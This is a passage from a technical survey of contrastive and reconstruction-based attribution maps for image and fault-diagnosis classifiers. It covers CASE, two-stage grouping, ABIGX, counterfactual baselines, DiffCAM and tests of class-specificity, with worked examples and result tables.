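The remainder $\tilde g_c$ is perpendicular to $\bar g$ and provides the weights for the feature maps. For their main experiments, Williamson and colleagues chose three confused classes from a confusion matrix, a table of how often the network mistakes each class for each other class.

For example, suppose a layer has two channels, one for a terrier's coat and one for its muzzle. The gradient of the explained breed is $(3,4)$, and the mean gradient of similar breeds is $(2,1)$. Then $\lambda = 10/5 = 2$ and the remainder is

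$$(3,4) - 2\,(2,1) = (-1,2)$$

If the two channels change in these proportions, the mean logit of the similar breeds stays the same, since $-1\times 2 + 2\times 1 = 0$, while the logit of the explained breed rises by 5. The negative weight on the coat offsets the support that the muzzle gives the other breeds. But a reader could easily misunderstand this weight, because increasing the coat channel by one unit raises the explained breed's logit by 3 and the others' by only 2. The plain difference between the gradients, $(1,3)$, gives the coat a positive weight.

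CASE is closely related to *Finer-CAM*, which subtracts a fixed fraction $\gamma$ of a similar class's score. CASE recalculates the amount to subtract, $\lambda$, for each image. In the terrier example, it subtracts twice the competing gradient. If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, $\lambda$ is negative and CASE adds the competing gradient.

Because of the projection, CASE also depends on the part of the logits that all classes share. Subtracting twice the value of the coat channel from every logit changes the two gradients to $(1,4)$ and $(0,1)$ without affecting any probability. Now $\lambda = 4$ and the remainder is $(1,0)$, so CASE highlights only the coat, although the difference between the gradients is still $(1,3)$.

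To check whether the maps mark pixels that matter to the prediction, Williamson and colleagues removed the most salient pixels and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. The table gives the average drop in percentage points.

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet-201 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASE | 20.5 | 11.6 | 14.1 | 13.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 19.2 | 11.3 | 13.6 | 13.3 |
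| Grad-CAM++ | 18.7 | 12.4 | 14.0 | 10.2 |
| LayerCAM | 16.9 | 12.5 | 14.1 | 15.4 |
| Score-CAM | 20.6 | 12.5 | 13.5 | 14.7 |
| Ablation-CAM | 17.0 | 11.4 | 13.4 | 13.5 |

CASE did significantly better than LayerCAM and Ablation-CAM on ConvNeXt. On DenseNet and ResNet, it did not differ significantly from any other method. On VGG, two older methods, LayerCAM and Score-CAM, did significantly better than CASE. Williamson and colleagues write that Grad-CAM++, also an older method, did better too, but it scored well below CASE in their own figures.

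CASE separates the classes better but doesn't find pixels that matter more to the prediction. Williamson and colleagues argue that these results are consistent, because features shared with other classes can affect the confidence more than distinctive ones. In the earlier dog example, removing the fur reduced the probability far more than removing the snout. They recommend CASE for finding what separates two plausible classes, and a method without contrast for finding the pixels whose removal lowers the confidence most.

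The overlap between the maps and the drop in confidence stayed about the same for sets of 1, 3, 5 or 10 confused classes. But all these sets contained the classes most often confused with the explained one, so the result may not hold for other kinds of sets, such as the classes that compete in a particular photograph.

### Grouping the likely classes

A photograph with several objects needs more than one kind of comparison. *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a picture with two instruments. The network's five most likely classes are cello (0.839), acoustic guitar (0.081), banjo (0.036), violin (0.021) and electric guitar (0.008). "Cello" and "violin" are competing labels for the instrument on the right, and the other three are labels for the one on the left. To explain "cello", the weighted contrast of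 Wang and Wang would give about half the weight to "acoustic guitar" and only 13% to "violin". The resulting map would largely show where the cello is, not why it isn't a violin.

Xie and colleagues therefore group the classes before comparing them. They run the classifier on its training images, list the most likely classes for each image, and group classes that often appear together in these lists. For a new image, they take the most likely classes until the combined probability exceeds 95%, up to a maximum of five, and split them into these groups.

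The first stage then compares the groups. The probability of a group $G$ is the sum of its classes' probabilities, and its logit is $\log\sum_{c\in G} e^{S_c}$. The map for a group is its own map minus the map for all the other groups combined, with negative values set to zero. In the second stage, each class competes only with the rest of its group, and only in the region that the first stage marked:

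$$V_c = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(H_c - H_{G\setminus c}\big)$$

where $H_{G\setminus c}$ is the map for the other classes in the group combined. In the example, the second stage marks the bottom of the body for "cello" and the middle of the strings for "violin".

For gradients of logits, the second stage is the weighted contrast restricted to the group, before the ReLU and the restriction to a region.

Xie and colleagues evaluated the method on 10,000 ImageNet images. They deleted the most salient pixels one by one and recorded $P_c\,(1-P_{G\setminus c})$, the probability of the explained class multiplied by one minus the combined probability of its rivals in the group. This score should fall quickly if the deleted pixels favour the class over those rivals. The table gives the results for ResNet-50 with maps from RISE, a method that covers random parts of the image and records the output. The first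 column is the average area under the score's curve, where lower is better. The second is the total drop in the score, with a penalty for marking many pixels, where higher is better.

| Explanation | Area (thousandths) | Drop (hundredths) | Correct matches, experts | Correct matches, beginners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate map for each class | 5.18 | 8.19 | 45% | 40% |
| One stage, subtraction | 4.65 | 8.35 | – | – |
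| One stage, multiplication | 4.96 | 7.01 | 57% | 51% |
| Two stages | 4.08 | 8.97 | 83% | 75% |

The one-stage methods compare each class with all the other likely classes at once. One subtracts the map of those other classes, and the other, an older method, multiplies by an inverted version of that map. With RISE, adding the subtraction and adding the groups reduced the area by similar amounts. With Grad-CAM, adding the groups reduced the area more. It fell from 7.54 to 7.19 with the one-stage subtraction and to 5.78 with two stages.

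These figures favour the two-stage method because the score counts only rivals in the same group. A one-stage map for "cello" must also distinguish cellos from guitars, which the score does not measure. The results still show that a general contrast is a poor substitute for a specific one when the user asks "why cello rather than violin?".

The last two columns come from a user study with 60 postgraduates in a machine learning course and 60 first-year students, each of whom saw one type of explanation. Participants matched two maps with two class names. Guessing would give 50%, so the separate maps did not help. With two stages, a participant could, for example, match "ambulance" with the map that marked a red cross.

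The study left out the one-stage subtraction, so it doesn't show how much of this improvement came from the groups. The task also tests whether a map fits what people already know about a class. For example, people would match a red cross with "ambulance" even if the network had relied on something else.

### What happens to shared features

The earlier photograph of a dog shows how much the results depend on the comparison classes. The fur contributes 10 to both the dog logit and the cat logit. The snout contributes 2 to the dog logit and $-2$ to the cat logit. Neither affects the "minibus" logit. The table gives the scores of fur and snout in the dog map. The CASE column uses the gradients from that example, which also include a channel for whiskers. The competition column uses the contributions without rescaling.

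| "Dog" compared with | Subtracting the mean map | Competition | CASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 and 4 | 0 and 2 | 17.8 and 0.4 |
| Cat and minibus | 5 and 3 | 5 and 2 | 17.8 and 0.4 |
| Minibus | 10 and 2 | 10 and 2 | undefined |

Subtraction and competition give the fur the same credit here. It gets none when the only alternative is another furry animal, half its original credit when "minibus" is added, and all of it when "minibus" is the only alternative. A user who sees only the final map cannot tell which of these comparisons produced it.

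CASE behaves differently because the snout and the whiskers each change the dog and cat logits in opposite directions. This makes $\lambda$ negative ($-7/9$), so CASE adds part of the cat gradient and strengthens the attribution to the fur, which it should remove. Adding "minibus" to the set changes nothing, since only the direction of the mean gradient matters. With "minibus" alone, the gradient is zero and has no direction. CASE separated the classes on every real network in the study, so gradients as opposed as these are probably rare among the confused classes it uses. But the example shows that a gradient perpendicular to a competitor's can still include features the two classes share.

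The two-stage method would make no comparison for this image. The probability of "dog", 0.98, already exceeds 95%, so "dog" would be the only likely class and the user would get the ordinary map. That is sensible if the purpose is to show which other classes the network assigned substantial probability. A user who wants to know what distinguishes the dog from a cat would have to add "cat" by hand.

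### Do the numbers still explain an output?

Subtracting one integrated gradients map from another preserves completeness, so the result adds up to the change in the difference between the two scores. The competition doesn't preserve completeness. In the table above, the dog map for the comparison with "cat" and "minibus" adds up to 7, which is neither a logit nor a difference between logits. The share at each pixel depends on the scores of all the classes there, and the threshold removes some scores. A user can still rank the pixels, but cannot treat the snout's two sevenths of the total as its share of a logit or of a difference between logits.

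CASE falls in between. For a single image, its weights are the gradient of $S_c - \lambda\bar S$ with $\lambda$ held fixed, where $\bar S$ is the mean logit of the confused classes. In the dog example, the scores add up to 18.2, which is the dog logit of 12 plus 7/9 of the cat logit of 8. But $\lambda$ changes from image to image, so two CASE maps for the same class may explain different quantities. If a final ReLU is applied, the scores also no longer add up to $S_c - \lambda\bar S$.

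The ReLU in the two-stage method has the same effect, since it discards the evidence against a class. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) shows why methods include this step anyway. It compares raw scores, scores minus the average over classes at each location, and only the positive part of those differences. On VGG16 and ResNet-50, keeping only the positive part gave sparser maps that matched the target object much better, because the signed maps also showed regions that supported competing classes. Methods therefore score better on localisation tests when they leave out counter-evidence, although only the signed map describes the whole comparison.

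A method can compare classes and still produce maps whose sums are meaningful. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) describes a classifier with an internal variable $z$ for the location of the cue in the image. The map for class $y$ is the joint probability $p(y,z\mid x)$. Suppose the values for "dog" are 0.6 on the left of the image and 0.1 on the right, and those for "cat" are 0.2 and 0.1. Adding up each map gives the class probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3. Adding the two maps at each location gives 0.8 and 0.2, the probabilities that the cue for either class was there. All the values together must sum to one, so a larger value for one class still leaves less for the others. A user can also add up the maps of all dog breeds to see what supports "dog" in general. But this works only for a classifier built around such a variable, whereas the other methods can explain a network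 that is already trained.

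## Measuring contributions from a reconstructed input

Reconstruction-based attributions change the baseline, whereas contrastive methods change the target score or combine the maps of several classes. They alter the input until it looks normal or belongs to another class, then measure each variable's contribution relative to the altered input. Unlike a black image, which is the same for every photograph, this baseline can keep features that are irrelevant to the decision, such as the lighting.

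### Adjusting one variable at a time

The idea comes from process monitoring, where Alcala and Qin proposed it as a remedy for fault smearing. A monitoring system measures how abnormal a reading $x$ is with an index $x^T M x$. The matrix $M$ determines the kind of index, such as the squared residual of a PCA model. Sensor $i$ scores the most that this index can fall when only its reading changes:

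$$\mathrm{RBC}_i = x^TMx - \min_f\,(x-f\xi_i)^TM(x-f\xi_i) = \frac{(\xi_i^TMx)^2}{m_{ii}}$$

Here $\xi_i$ is the vector with a 1 for sensor $i$ and zeros elsewhere, and $m_{ii}$ is the $i$-th diagonal element of $M$.

Suppose two sensors have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6, and $M$ is the inverse of their covariance matrix. Sensor 1 breaks and reads 4, while sensor 2 correctly reads 0. The index is 25. Setting sensor 1 to 0 lowers the index to 0, so sensor 1 scores 25. Changing only sensor 2 lowers the index most when it is set to 2.4, the value one would expect if sensor 1 were right. The index is then 16, so the healthy sensor scores 9. The two scores add up to 34, more than the index.

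Still, no other sensor can score higher than the broken one. If only sensor $j$ deviates, by an amount $f$, it scores $m_{jj}f^2$ and any other sensor $i$ scores $m_{ij}^2f^2/m_{ii}$. Because the index is never negative, $m_{ij}^2 \le m_{ii}m_{jj}$, so the second score cannot exceed the first.

With random noise, the choice of index strongly affects how often the scores identify the right sensor. In their six-sensor simulations, Alcala and Qin compared the squared residual, the distance from the mean within the PCA components, and an index that combines the two. For the same set of detected faults, the scores identified the right sensor in 90.9% of cases with the squared residual, 57.6% with the distance and 97.9% with the combined index.

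In the two-sensor example, the smearing disappears if each sensor gets credit only for the reduction in the index that adjusting the other sensor alone cannot achieve. Adjusting sensor 2 alone leaves the index at 16, and adjusting both lowers it to 0, so sensor 1 scores 16. Adjusting sensor 1 alone already lowers the index to 0, so sensor 2 scores 0.

*LaplaceDiag* (Niggemann, 2026) tested separate and joint scoring of this kind on a simulated plant with two pumps and three tank-level sensors. The adjustment followed a pump's normal effect on the tank levels instead of changing a single sensor's reading. In each of 120 recordings, one pump had lost 40% or 60% of its effectiveness. Separate scoring flagged only the faulty pump in 70 recordings and both pumps in 49. Joint scoring, with a slightly different version of the prediction model, flagged only the faulty pump in 89 and both in 28. Neither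 flagged the healthy pump alone, so most errors were ambiguous diagnoses, as smearing would produce. Niggemann's own method re-estimates each pump's effect from recent data and compares it with the healthy effect. It flagged only the faulty pump in 113 recordings.

### How ABIGX finds its baseline

ABIGX, the method of Zhuo and colleagues, extends reconstruction to neural classifiers and adjusts all variables together. It has three steps.

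1. Define an index of abnormality for the classifier. ABIGX takes the activations $h(x)$ of a late layer, usually the one before the output, and measures their squared distance from the average activations of normal samples: $D(x) = \lVert h(x) - \bar h_{\text{normal}}\rVert^2$.
2. Search for a nearby input that looks normal. Starting from the faulty reading $x$, the search repeatedly changes the variables in the direction that lowers $D$ fastest, while staying within a set distance of $x$. The result is the reconstructed input $x'$.
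3. Compute integrated gradients of the fault's logit along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$.

ABIGX therefore changes only the baseline. Its target score is still a single logit, so the part common to all the logits affects the map.

The same method works for a PCA detector if the squared residual replaces both $D$ and the logit. Zhuo and colleagues prove that, with this substitution, adjusting one variable at a time gives exactly the scores of Alcala and Qin. Adjusting all variables together gives the ordinary contribution plot, which can rank a healthy sensor first.

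The earlier PCA model, with three sensors and the single residual direction $(6,3,2)/7$, shows how this happens. If a fault makes sensor 3 read 7 instead of 0, the reconstruction, which is the nearest reading with no residual, is about $(-1.7, -0.9, 6.4)$. The reading of the faulty sensor has barely changed, while that of the healthy sensor 1 has moved three times as far. The result is normal only by the index, which measures only the residual direction.

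### Paths that cross other faults

Zhuo and colleagues argue that ordinary integrated gradients can give wrong attributions because the line from a normal sample to the faulty one may pass through inputs that the classifier assigns to some other fault. Gradients at those inputs reflect the boundary between the wrong classes.

Such a detour is easy to produce in the three-fault example. Let the explained reading again be $(4,3,0)$, which the classifier assigns to fault 1, and let the baseline be a normal sample with some noise on sensor 2, $(0, 1.5, 0)$. Halfway between them is $(2, 2.25, 0)$, where fault 2 is the most likely class, with a probability of 0.58. On the line from the average normal reading, $(0,0,0)$, to the explained reading, the probability of fault 2 never exceeds about 7%. In this case, using the average of the normal samples as the baseline avoids the detour without any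 search.

The detour would do no harm with the original logits of the three-fault example, because the gradient of a linear logit is the same everywhere. In a neural network, the gradient changes along the path. Zhuo and colleagues plot this for one sample of fault 6 in the Tennessee Eastman Process. Partway along the line from a normal sample, the combined probability of fault 6 and normal operation drops sharply, so other faults must have become likely. The gradient's component for the valve XMV(3), one of the two root variables, is almost zero over nearly the same stretch. The ABIGX path avoids this region.

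The same plot shows why the plain gradient map missed the valve. The map uses the gradient for XMV(3) at the faulty reading, where the gradient is much smaller than near normal operation. Integrated gradients were designed to address this problem of vanishing gradients.

The evidence for the detours comes from one sample, and Zhuo and colleagues claim only that ABIGX is "more likely" to avoid them. The method can still cross another fault's region because its search depends only on the distance from normal activations. Whether these gradients are noise also depends on the foil. They are relevant if someone wants to know why the classifier chose fault 6 over the fault in between.

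### Does ABIGX smear less in theory?

Zhuo and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument, based on the toy dataset described earlier, in which each of $N$ types of fault raises one sensor by $f$. The gradient's degree of smearing there was $(N-1)/N$. Integrated gradients multiply each weight by the sensor's distance from the baseline. With the average normal reading as the baseline, that distance is about $f$ for the faulty sensor, but only noise for the others. The average size of Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.8\sigma$, so the degree becomes

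$$\frac{N-1}{N}\cdot\frac{\sigma}{f}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}$$

With ten types of fault and $f = 4\sigma$, it is 0.18, compared with 0.9 for the gradient. It tends to zero as the fault grows.

Their next theorem states that ABIGX always has a lower degree than integrated gradients. The proof uses the class scores $Wx$ as the representation and takes a single step of the search, which changes the reading by a multiple of $W^TWx$. The matrix $W^TW$ has one value, $a$, on the diagonal and another, $b$, everywhere else among the sensors that faults disturb:

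$$a = \frac{1}{N^2}+\frac{N^2+N-1}{(2N-1)^2}, \qquad b = \frac{1}{N^2}-\frac{N+2}{(2N-1)^2}$$

For ten types of fault, $a$ is 0.312 and $b$ is $-0.023$. Because $b$ is not zero, a fault on one sensor makes the search change the healthy sensors too.

With three types of fault and no noise, for example, the weights for fault 1 are $3/5$, $-1/5$ and $-1/5$. If the reading is $(4,0,0)$, a step long enough to return sensor 1 to 0 also raises sensors 2 and 3 to 0.65. The high reading on sensor 1 had lowered the scores of faults 2 and 3, and raising their sensors brings those scores back towards normal. The contributions to fault 1 measured from this baseline are 2.4, 0.13 and 0.13. Integrated gradients from the average normal reading give 2.4, 0 and 0.

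The proof does not capture this effect because its formula for the degree omits the absolute values. With ten types of fault, the formula gives a negative degree once the fault exceeds about $4.3\sigma$, which the proof treats as lower than a positive one. The proof also assumes the same positive noise in every healthy sensor, although the noise in the toy dataset is independent and can have either sign.

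The table shows the effect of correcting these points, recalculated for ten types of fault. These figures do not appear in the ABIGX paper. The middle column gives the results with only the absolute values restored, and the last column gives the results with the noise also made independent.

| Size of the fault | Integrated gradients | ABIGX, absolute values restored | ABIGX, independent noise as well |
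|---|---|---|---|
| $4\sigma$ | 0.180 | 0.006 | 0.192 |
| $10\sigma$ | 0.072 | 0.040 | 0.092 |
| $20\sigma$ | 0.036 | 0.054 | 0.070 |
| $50\sigma$ | 0.014 | 0.062 | 0.067 |

The degree of smearing for ABIGX tends to 0.067 instead of zero. With only the absolute values restored, ABIGX smears less than integrated gradients for faults up to about $14.6\sigma$ and more for larger ones. An earlier line of the proof averages the noise away before taking absolute values, which would put this crossover point at $10.7\sigma$. With independent noise, ABIGX smears more at every fault size. The theorem is therefore false for the toy dataset.

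The difference also depends on stopping the search early. If the search runs until the distance is zero, every sensor with a nonzero weight returns to its normal mean, and ABIGX gives the same scores as integrated gradients with the average normal reading as the baseline. The linear case is therefore no reason to prefer ABIGX, and the argument for it depends on how it behaves with neural networks.

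### Tests on a chemical plant and on wafers

Zhuo and colleagues compared the methods on the Tennessee Eastman classifier and on a network that recognises four defect patterns on silicon wafers. A wafer map shows which chips on the wafer are defective, and the root cause is the set of pixels that form the pattern. The table gives the two measures described earlier: how well an attribution map ranks the true root causes (0.5 for a random ranking) and how consistent it is with the classifier's behaviour.

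| Method | Plant: root cause | Plant: consistency | Wafers: root cause | Wafers: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABIGX | 0.557 | 0.890 | 0.839 | 0.859 |
| ABIGX, one variable at a time | 0.584 | 0.723 | – | – |
| ABIGX, search guided by output probabilities | 0.608 | 0.726 | – | – |
| Gradient | 0.573 | 0.732 | 0.571 | 0.623 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.415 | 0.886 | 0.814 | 0.796 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.400 | 0.876 | 0.812 | 0.806 |

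On the plant, ABIGX and integrated gradients describe the classifier about equally well, but ABIGX finds root causes much better. The plain gradient, which has by far the worst smearing in the theory, finds them slightly better than ABIGX. Integrated gradients, which should smear much less than the gradient, do worse than a random ranking. So the degree of smearing in the toy dataset does not predict how well a method finds root causes on the plant.

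The best root-cause score, 0.608, came from a variant that guides its search by the classifier's output probabilities instead of the distance between activations. Zhuo and colleagues included this variant to show that the distance works better overall, but it does so on the consistency scores and not on root causes. They also added up the scores that each method gave to the root variables. ABIGX scored highest, at 0.075, ahead of the gradient at 0.072. If these are shares of the total, they are unimpressive, because an even split among 33 variables would give 0.06 to a fault with two root variables and 0.09 to one with three.

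ABIGX does better on the wafer data. It has the best score on both measures, although DeepLIFT places slightly more of its total credit on the root pixels (0.541 compared with 0.524). The results for the two datasets probably differ because defective chips are exactly where a wafer departs from normal, so any method that measures from a normal baseline tends to highlight them. In a plant, a fault spreads through pipes and control loops, and the variables that end up furthest from normal may not be the ones where it began.

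That would also explain the results for an autoencoder used as a detector and trained only on normal operation of the same plant. All five methods ranked the root variables worse than chance, including ABIGX (0.382), integrated gradients (0.395), the gradient (0.470) and one-variable ABIGX (0.478). ABIGX again matched the model's behaviour best.

### Reconstruction in recent fault diagnosis

Engineers still read contributions directly from a reconstruction. In *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues (2026) trained models on fault-free Tennessee Eastman data and split the reconstruction error among the sensors. In the case they show, the temperature of the reactor's cooling water had changed, and the variable for that water's flow contributed most. This leads an engineer to the right part of the plant,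 though the flow probably changed because the controller was compensating for the temperature. A separate network, with an accuracy of 98.76%, classifies the type of fault, so the highlighted variable doesn't explain that classification.

When faults spread, the order in which variables depart from normal may be more informative than how far they depart. Niggemann, Ehrhardt and Diedrich (2026), in *Reconstruction-Based Diagnosis through Gödel-Regularized Virtual Observability*, identify the cause as the component whose variable deviates first. If a component has no sensor, a network trained on normal data estimates its variable from the others. In simulated networks of 30 components, the method found the true cause in at least 99% of faults. With noise, delays, strong coupling and weak faults combined, the rate fell to 47%. Adding rules about physically possible values raised it to 66%, but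 this gain was not significant after correction for 90 comparisons.

Other work makes the foil explicit. *Interpretable Event Diagnosis in Water Distribution Networks* (2025) computes two separate alterations for an alarm in a water network. One concerns the detection of the fault, and the other is a further change that would switch the type of fault, for example from a broken sensor to a leak. An operator can therefore get separate answers to why there is an alarm and why it points to a leak.

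### Turning an image into another class

With photographs there is often no normal class, so the altered image has to belong to a specific other class. Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021), in *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, produce it with a cycle-GAN, a pair of networks that learn to translate images of one class into images of another and back. They train one for every pair of classes. They keep a translated image only if the classifier gives the new class a probability of at least 0.8. The translated image then takes the place of the black baseline. For an original $x$ and its translation $x^f$ into the foil class $f$, their version of integrated gradients is

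$$(x^f_i - x_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P_f\big(x+\alpha(x^f-x)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The foil now determines both the baseline and the target score, as it had to for sensor 2 to get credit in the comparison of fault 1 with fault 2. The target is a probability, so the part common to all the logits has no effect.

But a sensor's contribution to the foil's probability can differ from its contribution to the foil's lead over the original class. If fault 1 at $(4,0,0)$ turns into fault 2 at $(0,4,0)$, the two sensors contribute equally to the difference between the two logits, but sensor 1 contributes about 0.26 to the probability of fault 2 and sensor 2 about 0.74. The straight line between the readings passes through $(2,2,0)$, where normal operation is as likely as either fault. Sensor 2 contributes more because raising it rules out both fault 1 and normal operation, while lowering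 sensor 1 rules out only fault 1.

To test their maps, Eckstein and colleagues copy the highest-scoring regions of the original into the translated image and record how far the classifier returns to its original prediction. With a good map, copying a few pixels is enough to restore the prediction. The score is the area under the resulting curve. They used handwritten digits (MNIST), electron microscope images of synapses in fruit flies, and two artificial datasets of simple shapes. In Disc-A, the class is whether the number of triangles is odd or even. In Disc-B, each image contains two of three shapes, and the class is the missing one.

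| Dataset | Ordinary integrated gradients | With the translated image as baseline | Difference between the two images | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Synapses | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Disc-A | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Disc-B | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.48 |

With Disc-B, a class is predicted from the absence of a shape. No pixel of the original image shows that shape, and ordinary integrated gradients do no better than a random map. The translated image contains the shape, so comparing it with the original can show where the shape would have been.

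The fourth column shows the results of subtracting one image from the other, without using the classifier's gradients. On three of the four datasets, this works as well as integrated gradients from the translated image, which weakens the evidence for the attribution itself. Nearly all the improvement on those datasets comes from having a good pair of images. The gradients help only on the synapses, where the translation changes many things that don't matter to the classifier.

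Such maps could be most useful for the synapse images, because the classifier can tell which neurotransmitter a synapse releases, which human experts cannot do from these images. The maps highlighted features such as a subtle change of brightness in the gap between the cells.

The method is practical only for problems with few, similar classes. It needs one cycle-GAN for each pair of classes, so six classes need 15 and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet would need 499,500. Translation between very different classes, such as a mouse and a tree, is unlikely to work. Eckstein and colleagues also note that leaving out failed translations may bias the results, and that a generator may reproduce only some of the ways a class can look.

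A cheaper approach alters the image with the classifier's own gradients. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual-based Saliency Map* (a different group from Wang and Wang), search for a small change that lowers the logit of the predicted class $c$ and raises that of the foil $f$, while keeping the other logits steady. They minimise

$$S_c(x')^2 - S_f(x')^2 + \gamma\,\mathrm{MSE}$$

where MSE is the mean squared change in the logits of all other classes and $\gamma$ sets its weight. They then compute a map like Grad-CAM's, without the final ReLU, for the foil on both the original and the altered image. Regions where the foil's map became stronger form a negative map, which counts against the predicted class. Regions where it became weaker form a positive map.

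Squaring the logits in this formula causes two problems. If the foil's logit is negative, as logits often are, making its square larger pushes the logit further down. The formula also pushes the predicted class's logit toward zero, which has no special meaning because only differences between logits affect the probabilities. Using the difference $S_c - S_f$ would avoid both problems.

For the question "why flamingo rather than spoonbill?", the negative map marks the head and the positive map marks the body. Wang and colleagues say the positive map emphasises how similar the two bodies are, but a shared feature doesn't explain why the model would prefer one bird to the other. Their numerical tests mostly don't address the contrast. One test, which restores and deletes the highest-scoring pixels, measures only support for the predicted class. On ResNet-50, their method scored 40.06 on this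 test, compared with 39.95 for the best older method and 37.56 for Grad-CAM. In a study with 100 students, the students rated their confidence at an average of 4.34 out of 5 with the new maps and 4.02 with Grad-CAM. These ratings don't measure understanding, and the maps could have raised confidence without being right.

### Unrealistic reconstructions

A classifier may accept an altered input as normal, or as another class, when a person would not. Adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes designed to mislead a network, are the extreme case. Zhuo and colleagues describe their search as an adversarial attack on the faulty sample, so it can end at a reading that gives normal activations but that no working plant would produce.

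*Counterfactual-based Saliency Map* limits the whole change to a Euclidean length of 2, spread over the 150,528 colour values of an image, each between 0 and 1. Even at that limit, the typical change is about 0.005 per value, or little more than one brightness level out of 255. The "spoonbill" in the comparison therefore still looks like a flamingo to any human viewer. Wang and colleagues treat closeness to the original as a guarantee that the altered image is realistic, but adversarial examples are also close to real images.

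Unrealistic alterations can still correctly show what the network responds to. If an invisible change switches the prediction from flamingo to spoonbill, an auditor should know. But the map should not be read as a description of flamingos and spoonbills, or of what went wrong in a plant. Realistic alterations can misrepresent the network, because a generator trained on images of the two classes may change features that distinguish them but that the classifier ignores.

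Some methods try to satisfy both demands. *Faithful Counterfactual Visual Explanations (FCVE)* (2025) identifies which of the network's internal filters would have to change and leaves the pixels alone. *Generating Bearing Vibration Signals at User-Specified Fault Probabilities* (2026) describes methods for time-series sensor readings that alter only one continuous stretch of the signal or add temporal constraints. The method in *Interpretable Event Diagnosis in Water Distribution Networks* does not guarantee that the water network could produce the alterations it makes.

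A baseline can also be unsuitable because it contains some of the fault. Niggemann and colleagues predict normal behaviour from readings taken shortly before. If the fault had already begun by then, the prediction includes its effects and the deviation looks too small. ABIGX has a similar weakness when the allowed distance is too short for the search to reach normal activations. Variables that are faulty at both ends of the path then get too little credit.

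### Real examples as the reference

Comparing the image with a group of real images avoids the need for invented inputs. Li, Zhao and colleagues, in *DiffCAM* (unrelated to DiffGradCAM), illustrate the reason with a language test. A model uses students' earlier reading and writing marks to predict whether they will pass, and relies mainly on writing. It predicts that one student will fail, whose writing is as good as that of the average student who passes but whose reading is poor. The quickest way across the decision boundary is to raise the writing mark further, but the student differs from actual students who pass in having a lower reading mark.

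DiffCAM averages each feature map of the last convolutional layer over the image, which gives a list of numbers $z$, one per channel. It does the same for the reference images. If $\hat\mu$ is their mean and $V$ their scatter matrix, which describes how the channels vary among them, the weights of the channels are

$$w = V^{-1}(z - \hat\mu)$$

The map is the sum of the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight. A channel gets more weight if the image differs from the references in that channel and the references differ little from one another there.

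The user chooses the foil by choosing the group. Using all other classes gives a general explanation, while using a single class explains why the prediction was not that class. For example, with zeros as the references for an image of a 9, the map marks the lower part of the 9. The group can also be the image's own class. Li and colleagues compared zeros that a network had misread, mostly as sixes, with the other zeros, and the maps marked breaks in the loop and stray strokes.

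The formula for $w$ is Fisher's discriminant with one image in place of a class mean, so it has the same known weakness of giving weight to suppressor variables. Suppose two channels vary among the references like the two sensors at the start, with a correlation of 0.6, and an image exceeds the reference mean by 4 in channel 1 but matches it in channel 2. The weights are proportional to 6.25 and $-3.75$, so channel 2 lowers the map wherever it is active, even though the image is ordinary in that channel. The mean of the references also may not resemble any real image, especially if the group mixes many classes.

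Li and colleagues tested the choice of a foil on photographs of birds with labelled body parts, where a good map should mark the parts that differ between two species. For similar species, DiffCAM's overlap with the correct parts was 0.20, compared with 0.15 for GALORE, an earlier method, and 0.14 for a method that generates altered images. For randomly chosen species, the method that generates altered images scored slightly higher than DiffCAM (0.20 compared with 0.18). On chest X-rays, DiffCAM located pneumonia better than Grad-CAM, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.492 compared with 0.467.

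DiffCAM uses no logits, so the common part cannot affect it, and it also works for networks trained without classes. For the same reason, it does not explain a classification. A channel gets a large weight if it distinguishes the image from the references, even if the classifier's last layer ignores that channel. This may not matter to a doctor looking for abnormal tissue, but an auditor who wants to know why the network predicted pneumonia could get a map of something that did not affect the prediction.

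## How to test whether a map is specific to its class

A test of class-specificity has to establish that the map changes with the chosen class and that the change reflects what the classifier uses for each class. Most of the usual tests check only one of these. DiffCAM's maps can change with the class and still mark pixels that the classifier ignores. Guided backpropagation can mark pixels that matter, but its maps are nearly the same for every class.

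### Comparing the maps of two classes

The simplest test keeps the image and the network fixed, changes the explained class, and measures how similar the two maps are. Sixt and colleagues used it to expose methods whose maps converge, and it is now called the Random Logit test. *Finding the right XAI method* (2023) applies it to a network that assigns temperature maps to decades. It compares the attribution map for the predicted decade with the map for a randomly chosen one, using either their correlation or the structural similarity index (SSIM), where a lower score is better.

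SSIM compares two maps $A$ and $B$ patch by patch. It multiplies a term for the average brightness by this term for the pattern:

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances within the patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Identical maps score 1. Suppose a method ignores the network and draws random numbers for each class, so the covariance is about zero. With a standard deviation of 0.2 and the usual constant of 0.0009 for maps scaled from 0 to 1, the term is $0.0009/0.0809$, or about 0.01, which is an almost perfect result even though the maps explain nothing.

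Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove that uncorrelated maps get the lowest expected score when the covariance cannot be negative. The test they studied randomises the network's weights instead of changing the class, but it has the same problem because the formula contains only the two maps. The problem also affects real methods, because the gradients of ReLU networks resemble noise. In their experiments, the gradient, input times gradient and integrated gradients did better than guided backpropagation on this test. But when they covered parts of the image and recorded the change in the prediction, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than those three methods.

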